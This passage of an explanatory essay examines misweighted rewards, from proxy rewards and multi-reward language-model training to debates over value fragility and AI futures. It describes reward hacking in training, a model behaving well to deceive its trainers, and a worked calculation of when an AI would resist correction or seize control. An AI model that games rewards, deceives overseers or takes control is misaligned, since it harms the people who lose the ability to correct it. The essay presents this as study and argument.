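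Most of the training was therefore useful, and the harmful part lost about 2%. The first stage helps whenever the angle between the true reward and the proxy is less than 90 degrees, because the agent can move straight in the proxy's direction. Once the agent reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face, in a direction that may be worse for the true reward. Each further face turns the agent further from the proxy's direction, so the risk that the true reward will fall grows as training continues. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely.

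Karwowski and colleagues tested proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, including grids of up to 14 squares a side and random worlds with up to 512 states. They drew random pairs of rewards and blended each pair in different proportions, which gave them proxies at a range of angles from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. The falls were smaller for agents that gave little weight to later rewards.

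The 19.3% figure is not the failure rate for slightly wrong weights, because many of the proxies were almost at right angles to the true reward. The count also includes any fall in true reward, however small, and leaves out agents whose true reward rose throughout but ended well short of the best attainable.

### The price of stopping early

If training goes wrong only in its later stages, designers could stop it sooner. Karwowski and colleagues worked out when. Suppose the designers are confident that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, and the agent is currently moving at an angle φ to the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side, at an angle of φ + θ to the agent's movement. It is sure to keep rising only if that total is below 90 degrees, which is the same as

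cos φ > sin θ

The left side is the proxy's rate of improvement as a fraction of the fastest rate possible for the same amount of change in behaviour. The designers should stop when this fraction falls below sin θ, which is 17% for an angle of 10 degrees and 50% for 30 degrees.

The angle between the robot's true reward and its proxy is about 2.3 degrees, so the threshold is 4%. When the robot's day is full, the fraction drops to 2% and training stops. The robot keeps 98% of the attainable value, compared with 96% if it had continued. If cleaning is really worth 0.47 and repairs 0.53, the angle and stopping point are the same, but the robot should have continued until it did only repairs, so stopping early loses 5.5% of the attainable value.

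In the simulations, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential. For a slightly misweighted reward, the rule may well lose more true reward than it saves.

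### Reward weights in language models

Developers often train language models on several rewards at once, such as one for correct answers and another for short ones. Changing the weights sometimes has little effect. *ProSR* (2026) trains models to answer questions about where things are in images, using two penalties for unreliable reasoning, each with a weight of 0.1. The average score stayed between 68.5 and 69.3 when either weight was halved or doubled. The reasoning changed more, with one measure of unreliability rising from 0.0017 to 0.0186 when the weight on one penalty was halved.

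*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) compares replies to a request for sexually explicit content from two models with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. The model with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness flatly refused. The model with a weight of 0.5 also declined to write anything explicit, but offered a milder romantic scene. The replies differ noticeably, but the difference in weights is large and this is a single example.

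Some experiments limit how much the weights can change a model's behaviour. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) varies the weight on helpfulness while keeping every model at the same KL divergence, 0.1, from its starting point. Like the penalty in Liu's analysis, this limit should make behaviour change gradually with the weights.

In other experiments, raising the weight on an attribute made the model worse at that attribute. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) trained two open models, Llama and Qwen, to turn written descriptions of business procedures into diagrams. It scored each diagram for syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. The last column below adds up these scores using the 3 : 1 : 1 weights, regardless of the weights used in training.

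| Model | Weights in training | Syntax | Readability | Faithfulness | Total by 3 : 1 : 1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 0.86 |
| Llama | 3 : 1 : 1 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 0.68 |
| Qwen | 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 0.83 |
| Qwen | 3 : 1 : 1 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 0.83 |

Someone who really cares three times as much about syntax would have done better to train Llama with equal weights. This can't happen with a perfect maximiser, because maximising the true weights always scores at least as well on them as maximising any others. The table also makes the 3 : 1 : 1 Llama model look better than it was, since it covers only valid diagrams. That model produced 82 valid diagrams from 105 descriptions, and the one with equal weights produced 102.

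Chance may explain part of the difference. Rombach and colleagues used two rewards that were mathematically identical and differed only in the code that computed them, but Llama's syntax score was 0.869 with one and 0.926 with the other. When they skipped an earlier stage in which the model imitates good examples, the two scores were 0.839 and 0.664. Because identical rewards can produce gaps this large, it is risky to attribute any single result to the weights.

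### How a small weight can count in full

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent failure. They trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and a second for something easier. In one experiment the second reward was for a response of under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). In another it was for answering with a negative number, which is correct for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct.

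| Training reward | Brevity, small model | Brevity, larger model | Negative answers, small model | Negative answers, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48% | 63% | 48% | 63% |
| Equal weights | 14% | 22% | 3% | 4% |
| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for the other | 20% | 21% | 4% | 62% |
| Second reward only if the answer is correct | 45% | 58% | 49% | 63% |

With equal weights on correctness and brevity, both models stopped working through the problems and wrote only a guess, about nine tokens long. A weight of 0.1 usually did no better, although the larger model avoided collapse in the experiment with negative answers. Li, Woo and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the small model in that experiment. The lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative and only 2% or 3% correct, compared with 31% when the model was trained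 on correctness alone.

These figures show that the small model did not maximize its reward. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the collapsed model earns about 0.12 per answer, mostly from negative numbers. That is less than half of the roughly 0.28 that the model trained on correctness alone would earn under the same weights. Collapsing would give a higher reward only if the weight on negative answers were above about 0.23, so the error in the weights can't fully explain the collapse.

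The training algorithm can also give a small weight the same effect as a much larger one. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several answers to each problem. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard problem, all wrong, and four of them are negative. With a weight of 0.1, the negative answers earn 0.1 and the others earn nothing. The average and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the negative answers score +1 and the others −1. A weight of 0.001 produces the same scores, because the average and standard deviation shrink in proportion to the weight.

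The weight cancels out on every problem where no answer in the group is correct. Each such problem pushes the model towards negative answers at full strength, and as the model gives more of them, fewer groups contain a correct answer. Dropping the division did not help when the weights were equal, but negative answers do earn more in that case.

The last row of the table shows the remedy, which is to give the second reward only when the answer is correct. The larger model then wrote responses 44% shorter than with correctness alone and lost only five percentage points of accuracy. This remedy changes the form of the objective as well as its weights. Hardly anyone wants a short wrong answer, so part of what looks like sensitivity to the weights comes from adding the two rewards as if people valued brevity and correctness separately.

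Length penalties can cause similar trouble. In *OrderGrad* (2026), a model earned 1 for a correct answer and lost up to 0.2 for a long one. When trained with GRPO, the model performed poorly and its output collapsed. A perfect maximiser of this reward would give up only on problems where its chance of success was smaller than the penalty for trying, so it would never give up when that chance was above 20%. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) also reports that length penalties often make length and accuracy drop suddenly.

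### Weights for training and weights for values

Setting a weight too low can also hinder a model's learning. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) splits the reward between writing code in a valid format and getting the right answer. When the format had half the weight, performance fell to 48.5%, because the model settled for simple code that ran but didn't solve the problem. But with no credit for code that ran, the model earned rewards too rarely to learn well early in training. Even if users care only about the answer, rewarding only the answer may therefore produce fewer correct ones.

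The best weights may even change during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts them according to how fast the model is learning each objective, and gets better results on all the objectives than with fixed weights. The weights change to help the model learn, while the designers' values stay the same.

A reward that tracks quality well can still harm training if its weight is too large. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a model received extra reward for parts of its answers, and this reward agreed well with a reference measure of their quality. In one pair of runs with the same random seed, accuracy rose by 7 percentage points when the extra reward had a weight of 0.5, but fell from a peak of 27% to 15.5% when the weight was 5.

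### Correct weights, worse results

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) shows the gap between the two kinds of weight most clearly, in systems that classify images. Suppose doctors judge that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers often build this judgment into training by making the model's penalty for errors on pneumonia cases 99 times as large. They can also train the model without the weights, so that it learns how likely each disease is, and then use the weights to adjust its predictions.

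Autor and colleagues compared the two methods on chest X-rays and on everyday pictures, training each model five times. In each test, one class had 99 times the weight of any other, and they judged both methods by those weights.

| Class with the extra weight | Penalty, weights used in training | Penalty, weights used afterwards | Change in value of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | +5.8% |
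| Infiltration (another lung finding) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | +0.1% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | +0.9% |

In every test, applying the weights after training gave a lower average penalty than training with them. The final classifications changed little, except for pneumonia. They are less sensitive than the penalty, which depends on the exact probabilities. But a model trained without the weights and not adjusted afterwards did worse than one trained with them.

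Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things a model has to do, learning how likely each diagnosis is and choosing what to report. If the model puts the chance of pneumonia at q and there are only two possible diagnoses, the report with the lowest expected penalty under 99-to-1 weights is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

The model reports 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. The weights make the reports suitably cautious, but they also make them similar for patients with very different risks. The model gains little from learning to tell those patients apart, so it learns less about them. Multiplying both weights by the same number doesn't fix this, because engineers would normally offset the change by adjusting the learning rate.

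In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Gans (2026) works out when the second method is better in general. His main condition is that building in the weights makes extra information less valuable to the model during training. If that holds, and if what the two methods learn can be ranked by informativeness, training without the weights is at least as good for every possible set of values. With two diagnoses, the main condition holds when neither weight exceeds the weight of 1 used in ordinary training. It can fail when one of them does, because the weights can then push the model to learn more.

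The people using the predictions also have to apply their weights correctly. A doctor who considers missing a case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily should treat any patient whose chance of pneumonia is above 1%, but may not manage that calculation for every patient when in a hurry. Gans shows that when using detailed probabilities takes enough effort, it can be better to build the weights into the model. He applies the same reasoning to language models trained on human feedback. Building in one set of weights helps if the objective is stable and correct, but it makes the model less adaptable to users who weigh things differently, and it can magnify the harm if the reward is wrong.

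## Whether slightly wrong weights in a powerful AI would lose most of what matters

A doctor can overrule an image classifier, and engineers can retrain it. The larger worry about wrong weights concerns AI systems powerful enough to shape the whole future, which nobody may be able to overrule. Some researchers think the values of such a system would have to be exactly right, because slightly wrong ones would destroy almost everything people care about. The second-order result suggests a more hopeful argument:

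1. The AI values everything that humans value.
2. Its weights are close to the right ones.
3. Returns diminish over the range of outcomes it can reach, and its objective reflects this.
4. Nothing it does turns the things people value into something else.
5. Therefore, little value is lost.

If the four premises hold, the conclusion follows for small enough errors. With logarithmic values, getting every weight wrong by 10% does about as much harm as losing half a percent of all resources. People who reject the conclusion usually reject a premise or disagree about what counts as "little".

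### Leaving a value out

The best-known argument on the other side is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He imagines a mind that has every human value except boredom, and so replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone. A third values everything except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them.

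Each of these minds ignores one value completely, rather than giving it slightly too little weight. The mind without boredom may have a curvature error instead of a missing attribute. It could value the right experiences in the right proportions but count the billionth repetition of one as much as the first. It would then put everything into whichever experience scored slightly higher, like the council that closed every park because it used a linear proxy.

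In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), the AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that every difference between an AI's values and the right ones, however small, would be fatal. Alex Turner later replied in *Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'*. Someone who lists values by hand may forget consciousness, just as someone describing a face may forget the nostrils. A machine-learning system that has studied many faces will get some details wrong, but what it produces usually looks like a face. If Grace is right, learned values are more likely to have the wrong weights than to leave a value out entirely.

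Turner thinks both sides were arguing about an incomplete question. Fragility measures sensitivity, so the answer depends on what is slightly wrong and on what happens next. An error in the goal of a perfect maximiser may have very different effects from an error in the training of a system that learns its goals. The same flawed goal is less dangerous in a system that optimises mildly, or in a society that already manages its AI systems well. Two people can therefore agree about how wrong an AI's values are but disagree about the outcome, because one imagines a sudden takeover and the other a gradual spread of systems that people keep adjusting.

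Turner also reads Yudkowsky's claim more narrowly than most people do. He takes it to mean only that good futures don't happen by accident, because most goals are best served by using resources in ways that people don't value. That may well be true, but an AI with slightly misweighted human values has goals that come from human morals, so the narrow claim doesn't imply that such an AI would produce a bad future.

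### Getting close

Yudkowsky now relies less on the 2009 argument because he expects errors larger than slightly wrong weights. He and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores in training. In a comment quoted in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay on how human-like safe AI motivations need to be, Yudkowsky says that developers are "not likely to get that kind of close miss". He expects an AI to get some values roughly right in familiar situations but pursue something quite different elsewhere.

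Carlsmith is less pessimistic. AI models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training. Evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as a comparison, could not have made early humans want to spread their genes, because early humans had no concept of genes. Carlsmith adds that anyone who counts an AI's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence should also count its good behaviour in them. He still finds it plausible that the motivations of current systems would look very strange if people understood them.

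Training keeps a model's goals near the intended ones only if bad goals lead to bad behaviour that the training can penalise. As one commenter on Grace's post pointed out, a model that behaves well in order to deceive its trainers avoids the penalty, so its goals could be completely wrong. This is a reason to doubt that the weights will be close, but it doesn't show that close weights would do much harm.

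It is also hard to say what "close" means. In another comment on the post, the researcher John Wentworth argues that two outcomes may look similar to people but very different in an AI's internal representation of the world, or the other way round. Nobody knows how to write down the human sense of similarity, so nobody can easily check whether an AI shares it. Designers could compare weights by percentage or angle if they had a known list of attributes, but with a learned objective they would first have to find out what the attributes are.

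Wentworth later sketched a simple model of fragility, using the curvature of true value around the best outcome. Value falls quickly in some directions and slowly in others, and an error is dangerous if it moves the outcome in a steep direction. The sketch omits the fact that a pure weighting error moves the outcome only a short way in the steep directions, which limits the loss. This limit doesn't hold for an AI that gets the curvature wrong.

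### A universe of resources

A powerful AI might control far more than a city's budget, and it isn't obvious that value has diminishing returns on that scale. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value available. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great" and one worth more than 0.9 is near-best. They ask how many futures would exceed these thresholds if nobody made a serious effort to bring about the best one.

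On a linear view, doubling the resources that people use well doubles the value. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect some uses of matter and energy to be far better than almost all others, much as a few people are far richer than everyone else. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy that love brought him, and minds unlike ours might be capable of much better experiences. If they are right, even a society that used every galaxy would need to put most of its resources into almost exactly the best use to achieve a mostly great future.

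This is a good reason not to expect a near-best future by luck, but a much weaker reason to fear slightly wrong weights. If every attribute is a good and every weight is within 10% of the right one, the percentage guarantee still applies, and the AI achieves at least 82% of the best value. If a typical use of a galaxy is worth 1 and the best use is worth 1,000, the AI might pick a use worth 820, but never one worth 1, because the best use still scores hundreds of times higher than the typical one under the AI's own weights. Weights within 5% of the right ones are enough for a near-best future by Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, and weights within a third are enough for a mostly great one.

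The guarantee does not cover an AI that gives no weight to whatever makes the best use so good. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly worry about such failures. They describe futures in which people own digital minds and ignore their welfare, or in which a wrong theory of wellbeing guides everything. They also model the future's value as a product of independent factors. With five factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a future better than three-quarters of the others has only about 7% of the value of one better than 99.9% of them. But an AI that values all five factors doesn't leave them to chance. If it divided resources among five equally important factors with weights about 10% off, it would lose 2% or 3% of the value, although errors accumulate when there are many more factors.

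One mistake on their list really is a weighting error. Future generations might discount later years when they shouldn't. A society with a discount rate of 2% would accept a gain next year in exchange for losing half as much in every year from 2300 onwards, even if the losses continued for a million years. If the right rate is zero, a million years of those losses would add up to about 500,000 times the gain. A 2% rate makes the weight on the year 2300 about 98% too small, so the weights are not close to right in the sense the hopeful argument needs, even if the rate itself looks close to zero.

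### One part in 10²²

Some moral views put an upper limit on value. This makes a great future meaningfully easier to reach only if the limit applies to the value that humanity itself adds, and is low enough for humanity to get near it. A limit on the value of the whole universe hardly helps. The universe is probably so large, and contains so much value elsewhere, that anything humanity adds is a tiny share of the total, and over so small a range the total rises almost in proportion to what humanity adds.

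Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even then, the view is usually fussy about bad things. Suppose that goods and bads each have their own limit, so that x star systems' worth of goods has a value of x/(1 + x) and the same amount of bads has a value of −x/(1 + x). A hundred billion happy, free people living around one star would then be worth 0.5. Suppose civilisation spreads to all 10²² stars within reach, but one part in 10²² of what it creates is bad. The goods are worth almost exactly 1, but the bads amount to one star system's worth and subtract 0.5. This brings the total back to about 0.5, the threshold for a mostly great future.

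The arithmetic for the share is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it to the world spending less than a ten-millionth of a cent of its $400 trillion on bad things. The correct amount for that comparison is about four millionths of a cent, which is still extremely small.

It also depends heavily on where the limits lie. If reaching half of each limit took 1% of the stars instead of one star, a future could contain almost 1% of bads and still be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that there is little reason to set a limit that high, because the appeal of limits was that a happy society around one star already seemed close to ideal. That is a fair point about motivation, but it leaves a range of possible views that are neither nearly linear nor highly sensitive to tiny amounts of harm.

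On this view, slightly wrong weights would hardly matter. When goods are so close to their limit, giving up nine-tenths of them lowers the total by only about 10⁻²¹, while removing one star system's worth of bads raises it by 0.5. An AI with this objective would make that trade even if it gave bads a millionth of their proper weight. The future is at risk from an AI that adds up goods and bads linearly, and so treats one part in 10²² as negligible, or from one that doesn't recognise some of the bads at all.

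Weights can matter enormously if the limit applies to goods minus bads instead. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the only kind of view that is easy to satisfy, but they point out an odd consequence. If a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel a much larger amount of goods, adding one happy society around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Similarly, an AI whose weight on bads was off by one part in 10¹⁷ would misjudge the balance by about five star systems, which could be the difference between a future worth 0 and one worth 0.8. An AI will never be near that balance if it can create goods without bads, but it might be if its options all combine vast goods with vast harms, as the council's did with its highly polluting industrial project.

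### When copies stop adding value

MacAskill has since proposed a moral view with diminishing returns built in. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), he starts from the problem that most theories of value imply it would be best to fill the universe with copies of whichever life produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources. He thinks a world of varied, excellent lives is better than one of identical lives, even if each identical life is slightly happier.

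His solution is to imagine a map of all possible kinds of experience, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own place on the map and a small area around it. More experiences of the same kind make the area brighter, but each adds less than the one before, and the brightness has a maximum. The value of a world is the total brightness of the map, minus a similar total for bad experiences. In a toy version, brightness is x/(1 + x), where x is the amount of wellbeing in that part of the map.

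We can use that formula to compare the three kinds of error. Suppose there are ten equally valuable kinds of experience, far enough apart on the map not to affect each other, and an AI divides a fixed amount of wellbeing among them.

| Error in the AI's objective | Loss with 90 units of wellbeing | Loss with 900 units |
|---|---|---|
| Half the weights 10% too high, half 10% too low | 0.03% | 0.003% |
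| One kind of experience left out | 9% | 10% |
| Every repetition counts as much as the first | 89% | 90% |

As the AI gains resources, the loss from wrong weights shrinks because the AI fills every part of the map almost completely, while the other losses grow slightly. An AI that ignores saturation makes 900 units of a single experience, which is the future that Yudkowsky's mind without boredom would create. Replying to comments on his proposal, MacAskill agrees that the importance of variety is an old idea and cites Yudkowsky as an example.

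The full view gives less protection than the toy version. By default, MacAskill assumes that value rises almost in a straight line until there are a great many very similar experiences. In one formula he suggests, brightness is still within one part in 10,000 of a straight line at half its maximum. He also thinks there may be trillions of trillions of different kinds of experience. An AI that could fill only some of them would face a nearly linear choice. Small errors in its weights could then determine which kinds ever exist, though the percentage guarantee would still limit the loss.

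Suffering is harder to fit into the view. If its badness saturates too, adding more suffering of the same kind to a world that already contains an enormous amount counts for almost nothing. If its badness doesn't saturate, a tiny chance of a large enough amount of suffering outweighs any possible good. MacAskill thinks the treatment of very bad worlds is the strongest argument against his proposal. Others object to its starting point. According to *The reified referent*, a post that sides with the critics, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from the variety, and MacAskill answered that variety is part of the pattern of value in a world and need not benefit anyone in particular.

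If MacAskill is right, true value has the diminishing returns that the hopeful argument requires. But the AI's objective must have them too, and an AI that learned its values from today's choices might not acquire them, because nobody has ever had to choose between a trillion identical lives and a trillion different ones.

### Familiar values in unfamiliar conditions

An AI could give every value the right weight and still change what one of those values refers to. The main theories of wellbeing identify it with pleasant experience, with satisfied desires, or with a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these theories have similar practical implications today, because health, money and education usually improve wellbeing on all of them. People who care about wellbeing have therefore never had to decide which one they mean. But a civilisation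 that could design new minds might create beings that feel constant bliss and have no friends, knowledge or freedom. Their lives would be close to ideal if wellbeing is pleasant experience, but almost worthless if it is a list of goods like friendship and knowledge.

Carlsmith's earlier essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024) gives a general argument, known as extremal Goodhart, for expecting such surprises. A slightly wrong objective may agree well with the true one among familiar outcomes, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger set, in which the two may no longer be related. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong objective would then be no better, by human standards, than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to most people. Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight and needs a much better account of when and why the two objectives stop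 being related.

Slightly wrong weights alone don't break the relationship between what the AI optimises for and what is actually valuable. If the feasible set is a ball and the AI's weights point 10 degrees away from the true ones, the AI keeps 98.5% of the best value, measured from the centre of the ball, however large the ball becomes. For the relationship to disappear, something else has to go wrong, such as the AI's learned idea of happiness no longer matching the human one in extreme cases.

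Image classifiers offer mixed evidence on how often that happens. When researchers search for the image that a network responds to most strongly, they tend to get noise and strange patterns, not a perfect cat. But Carlsmith notes that an AI model draws a reasonable cat when asked for the most cat-like cat possible. He leans towards the search as the better test, but is not sure. People might also respond most strongly to images they would never call cats.

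In his 2024 essay, Carlsmith also points out that the argument isn't specific to machines. If any small difference in values ruins the future, then other people's values are a threat too, and so are your own after a book slightly changes your mind. Some of Carlsmith's friends, for example, see nothing wrong with endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky considers a ruined future.

One possible reply is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. This claim is independent of whether value is fragile. People's initial differences might disappear on reflection even if value is fragile, or they might persist but do little harm because it isn't. Carlsmith describes agreement on reflection as a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. He also asks whether utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would see each other's ideal universes as worthless.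 They would if each gave the other's favourite pleasure no value. If each thought it 95% as good as their own, each would lose 5% of the possible value in the other's ideal universe.

### A small share of an enormous total

Grace suggests that a somewhat misaligned AI might create "a wondrous utopia, just not the very best". Moorhouse and MacAskill would call many wondrous utopias failures. Both views can be true, because Grace compares the outcome with today's world, while Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it with the best feasible future. A happy society confined to the solar system would be far better than the world today but, on a linear view, less than a billionth as good as the best feasible future.

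Even for small errors, whether the loss seems large depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an AI controls 20 billion galaxies, and a 10% error in its weights does as much harm as losing 0.5% of its resources. The loss would be equivalent to 100 million galaxies, which is small compared with what the AI achieves but large compared with anything that has happened so far.

The share is often the more useful figure for practical decisions. Suppose wrong weights would lose 0.5% of the best feasible value, and that further research would fix them but delay the AI and so raise the risk of extinction. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, the research is worth doing only if it adds less than half a percentage point to that risk. If leaving out an attribute would lose 30% of the value, fixing the omission could justify an added risk of up to 30 percentage points. Many people would refuse to take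 risks of that size with everyone's lives, whatever the result of the calculation, and Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that a gamble can have the better expected outcome and still be wrong to take.

Their scale causes trouble when an AI is unsure which moral view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal credence to three views: one with no limits on value, one with limits on both how good and how bad things can get, and one with a limit only on how good they can get. They compare a safe plan, with a 90% chance of a happy society around one star, and an ambitious plan, with a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible dystopia.

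If all three views assign the same difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future, the safe plan is clearly better, and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. If each view has a similar influence over decisions in general, the plans are nearly equal. If the views assign the same values wherever their claims naturally overlap, for example to a given amount of suffering, the ambitious plan is much better.

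The same problem arises with swing weights, where the weight on an attribute depends on the range of the available options. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe is far larger than they had thought. Someone who had fixed the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future would then have had to cut the influence of the unlimited view to less than a billionth of what it had been, although nothing about morality had changed. Designers who want an AI's weights to be close to right would first have to settle how to set this scale, and the possible answers differ greatly.

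### Weights that nobody can correct

Grace thinks a lot depends on whether people can correct AI systems faster than those systems gain influence. Corporations, political movements and individuals already have goals that differ from everyone else's, and laws and social pressure limit most of the damage. Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on Grace's post, worries that advanced AI may be the last good chance to get values right, after which humanity would be stuck with any remaining errors.

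Suppose an AI manages all of society's resources for a thousand years, with every weight off by 10% at the start. If nobody can correct the weights, the loss equals about five years of resources. If people halve the errors every decade, each decade's loss is a quarter of the previous decade's, and the total is about 24 days of resources. Over a billion years, the uncorrected loss grows to five million years of resources, while the corrected loss is still about 24 days.

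Even so, five million years out of a billion is the same half a percent as before. If the hopeful argument's premises are true, the share stays small even when the error is permanent. The greater danger is that one of those premises is false and nobody can do anything about it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that in many past societies, most people did not see that slavery or the subjugation of women was wrong. A machine that permanently adopted one of those societies' values would have had missing attributes rather than slightly wrong weights, and its makers would not have known.

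Space settlement could make some errors permanent even if people can still change the AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the first wave of settlement may claim almost all the resources that humanity will ever have, possibly within decades if AI makes industry grow explosively. Correcting the weights afterwards might not give anyone the power to take those resources back.

The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a critique of the saturation view, gives a different reason to keep values open to change. It argues that people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results, so no theorist can work out the best future in advance. On this view, the right weights don't exist yet, and an AI that fixed them now would stop people from discovering them. But values left open could drift into something worthless, a risk that Moorhouse and MacAskill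 also mention.

An AI with nearly right values would lose something by its own standards if people corrected it, but that loss would also be second-order, so it would have little reason to risk resisting. Suppose an AI would get 99.5% of what it wants if people stayed in control, 100% if it seized control, and nothing if it tried and failed. Seizing control would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 99.5%. If value were so fragile that the AI would get only 1% of what it wants under human control, any chance above 1% would be enough.

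Carlsmith similarly describes the AI's choice as depending on how satisfied it is with cooperating, how much it wants power, how much it fears failure, and which actions it refuses to take. He warns that if an AI could take over with almost no effort or risk, even one with perfect values might do it for some small gain. Nearly right weights therefore make a takeover less tempting but are not enough to prevent one.

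Carlsmith concludes that developers shouldn't try to build an AI whose values they would trust to run the universe without correction. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that such values would have to be exactly right. He would rather have AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he expects that goal to tolerate larger errors. A rule against certain actions works as a filter. If a council rejects any plan with more than 10 points of harm but underrates harm by 10%, it will accept some plans with 11 points but still reject one with 1,000. Steven Byrnes, another commenter on Grace's post, similarly suggests that an AI that respected people's wish to stay in control would ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible.

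A filter can fail if the AI searches hard for ways around it. An AI that wants to make as much money as possible without lying may look for the most misleading statement that doesn't quite count as a lie. If there are many routes to power and the obvious ones are blocked, the AI may just take another. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously and would also limit what AI systems can do, so that less depends on their motives. People have tried to argue in detail that small errors in an AI's long-term goals would lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that nobody has yet done this for small errors in its willingness to obey, though nobody has shown that those errors are safe either.
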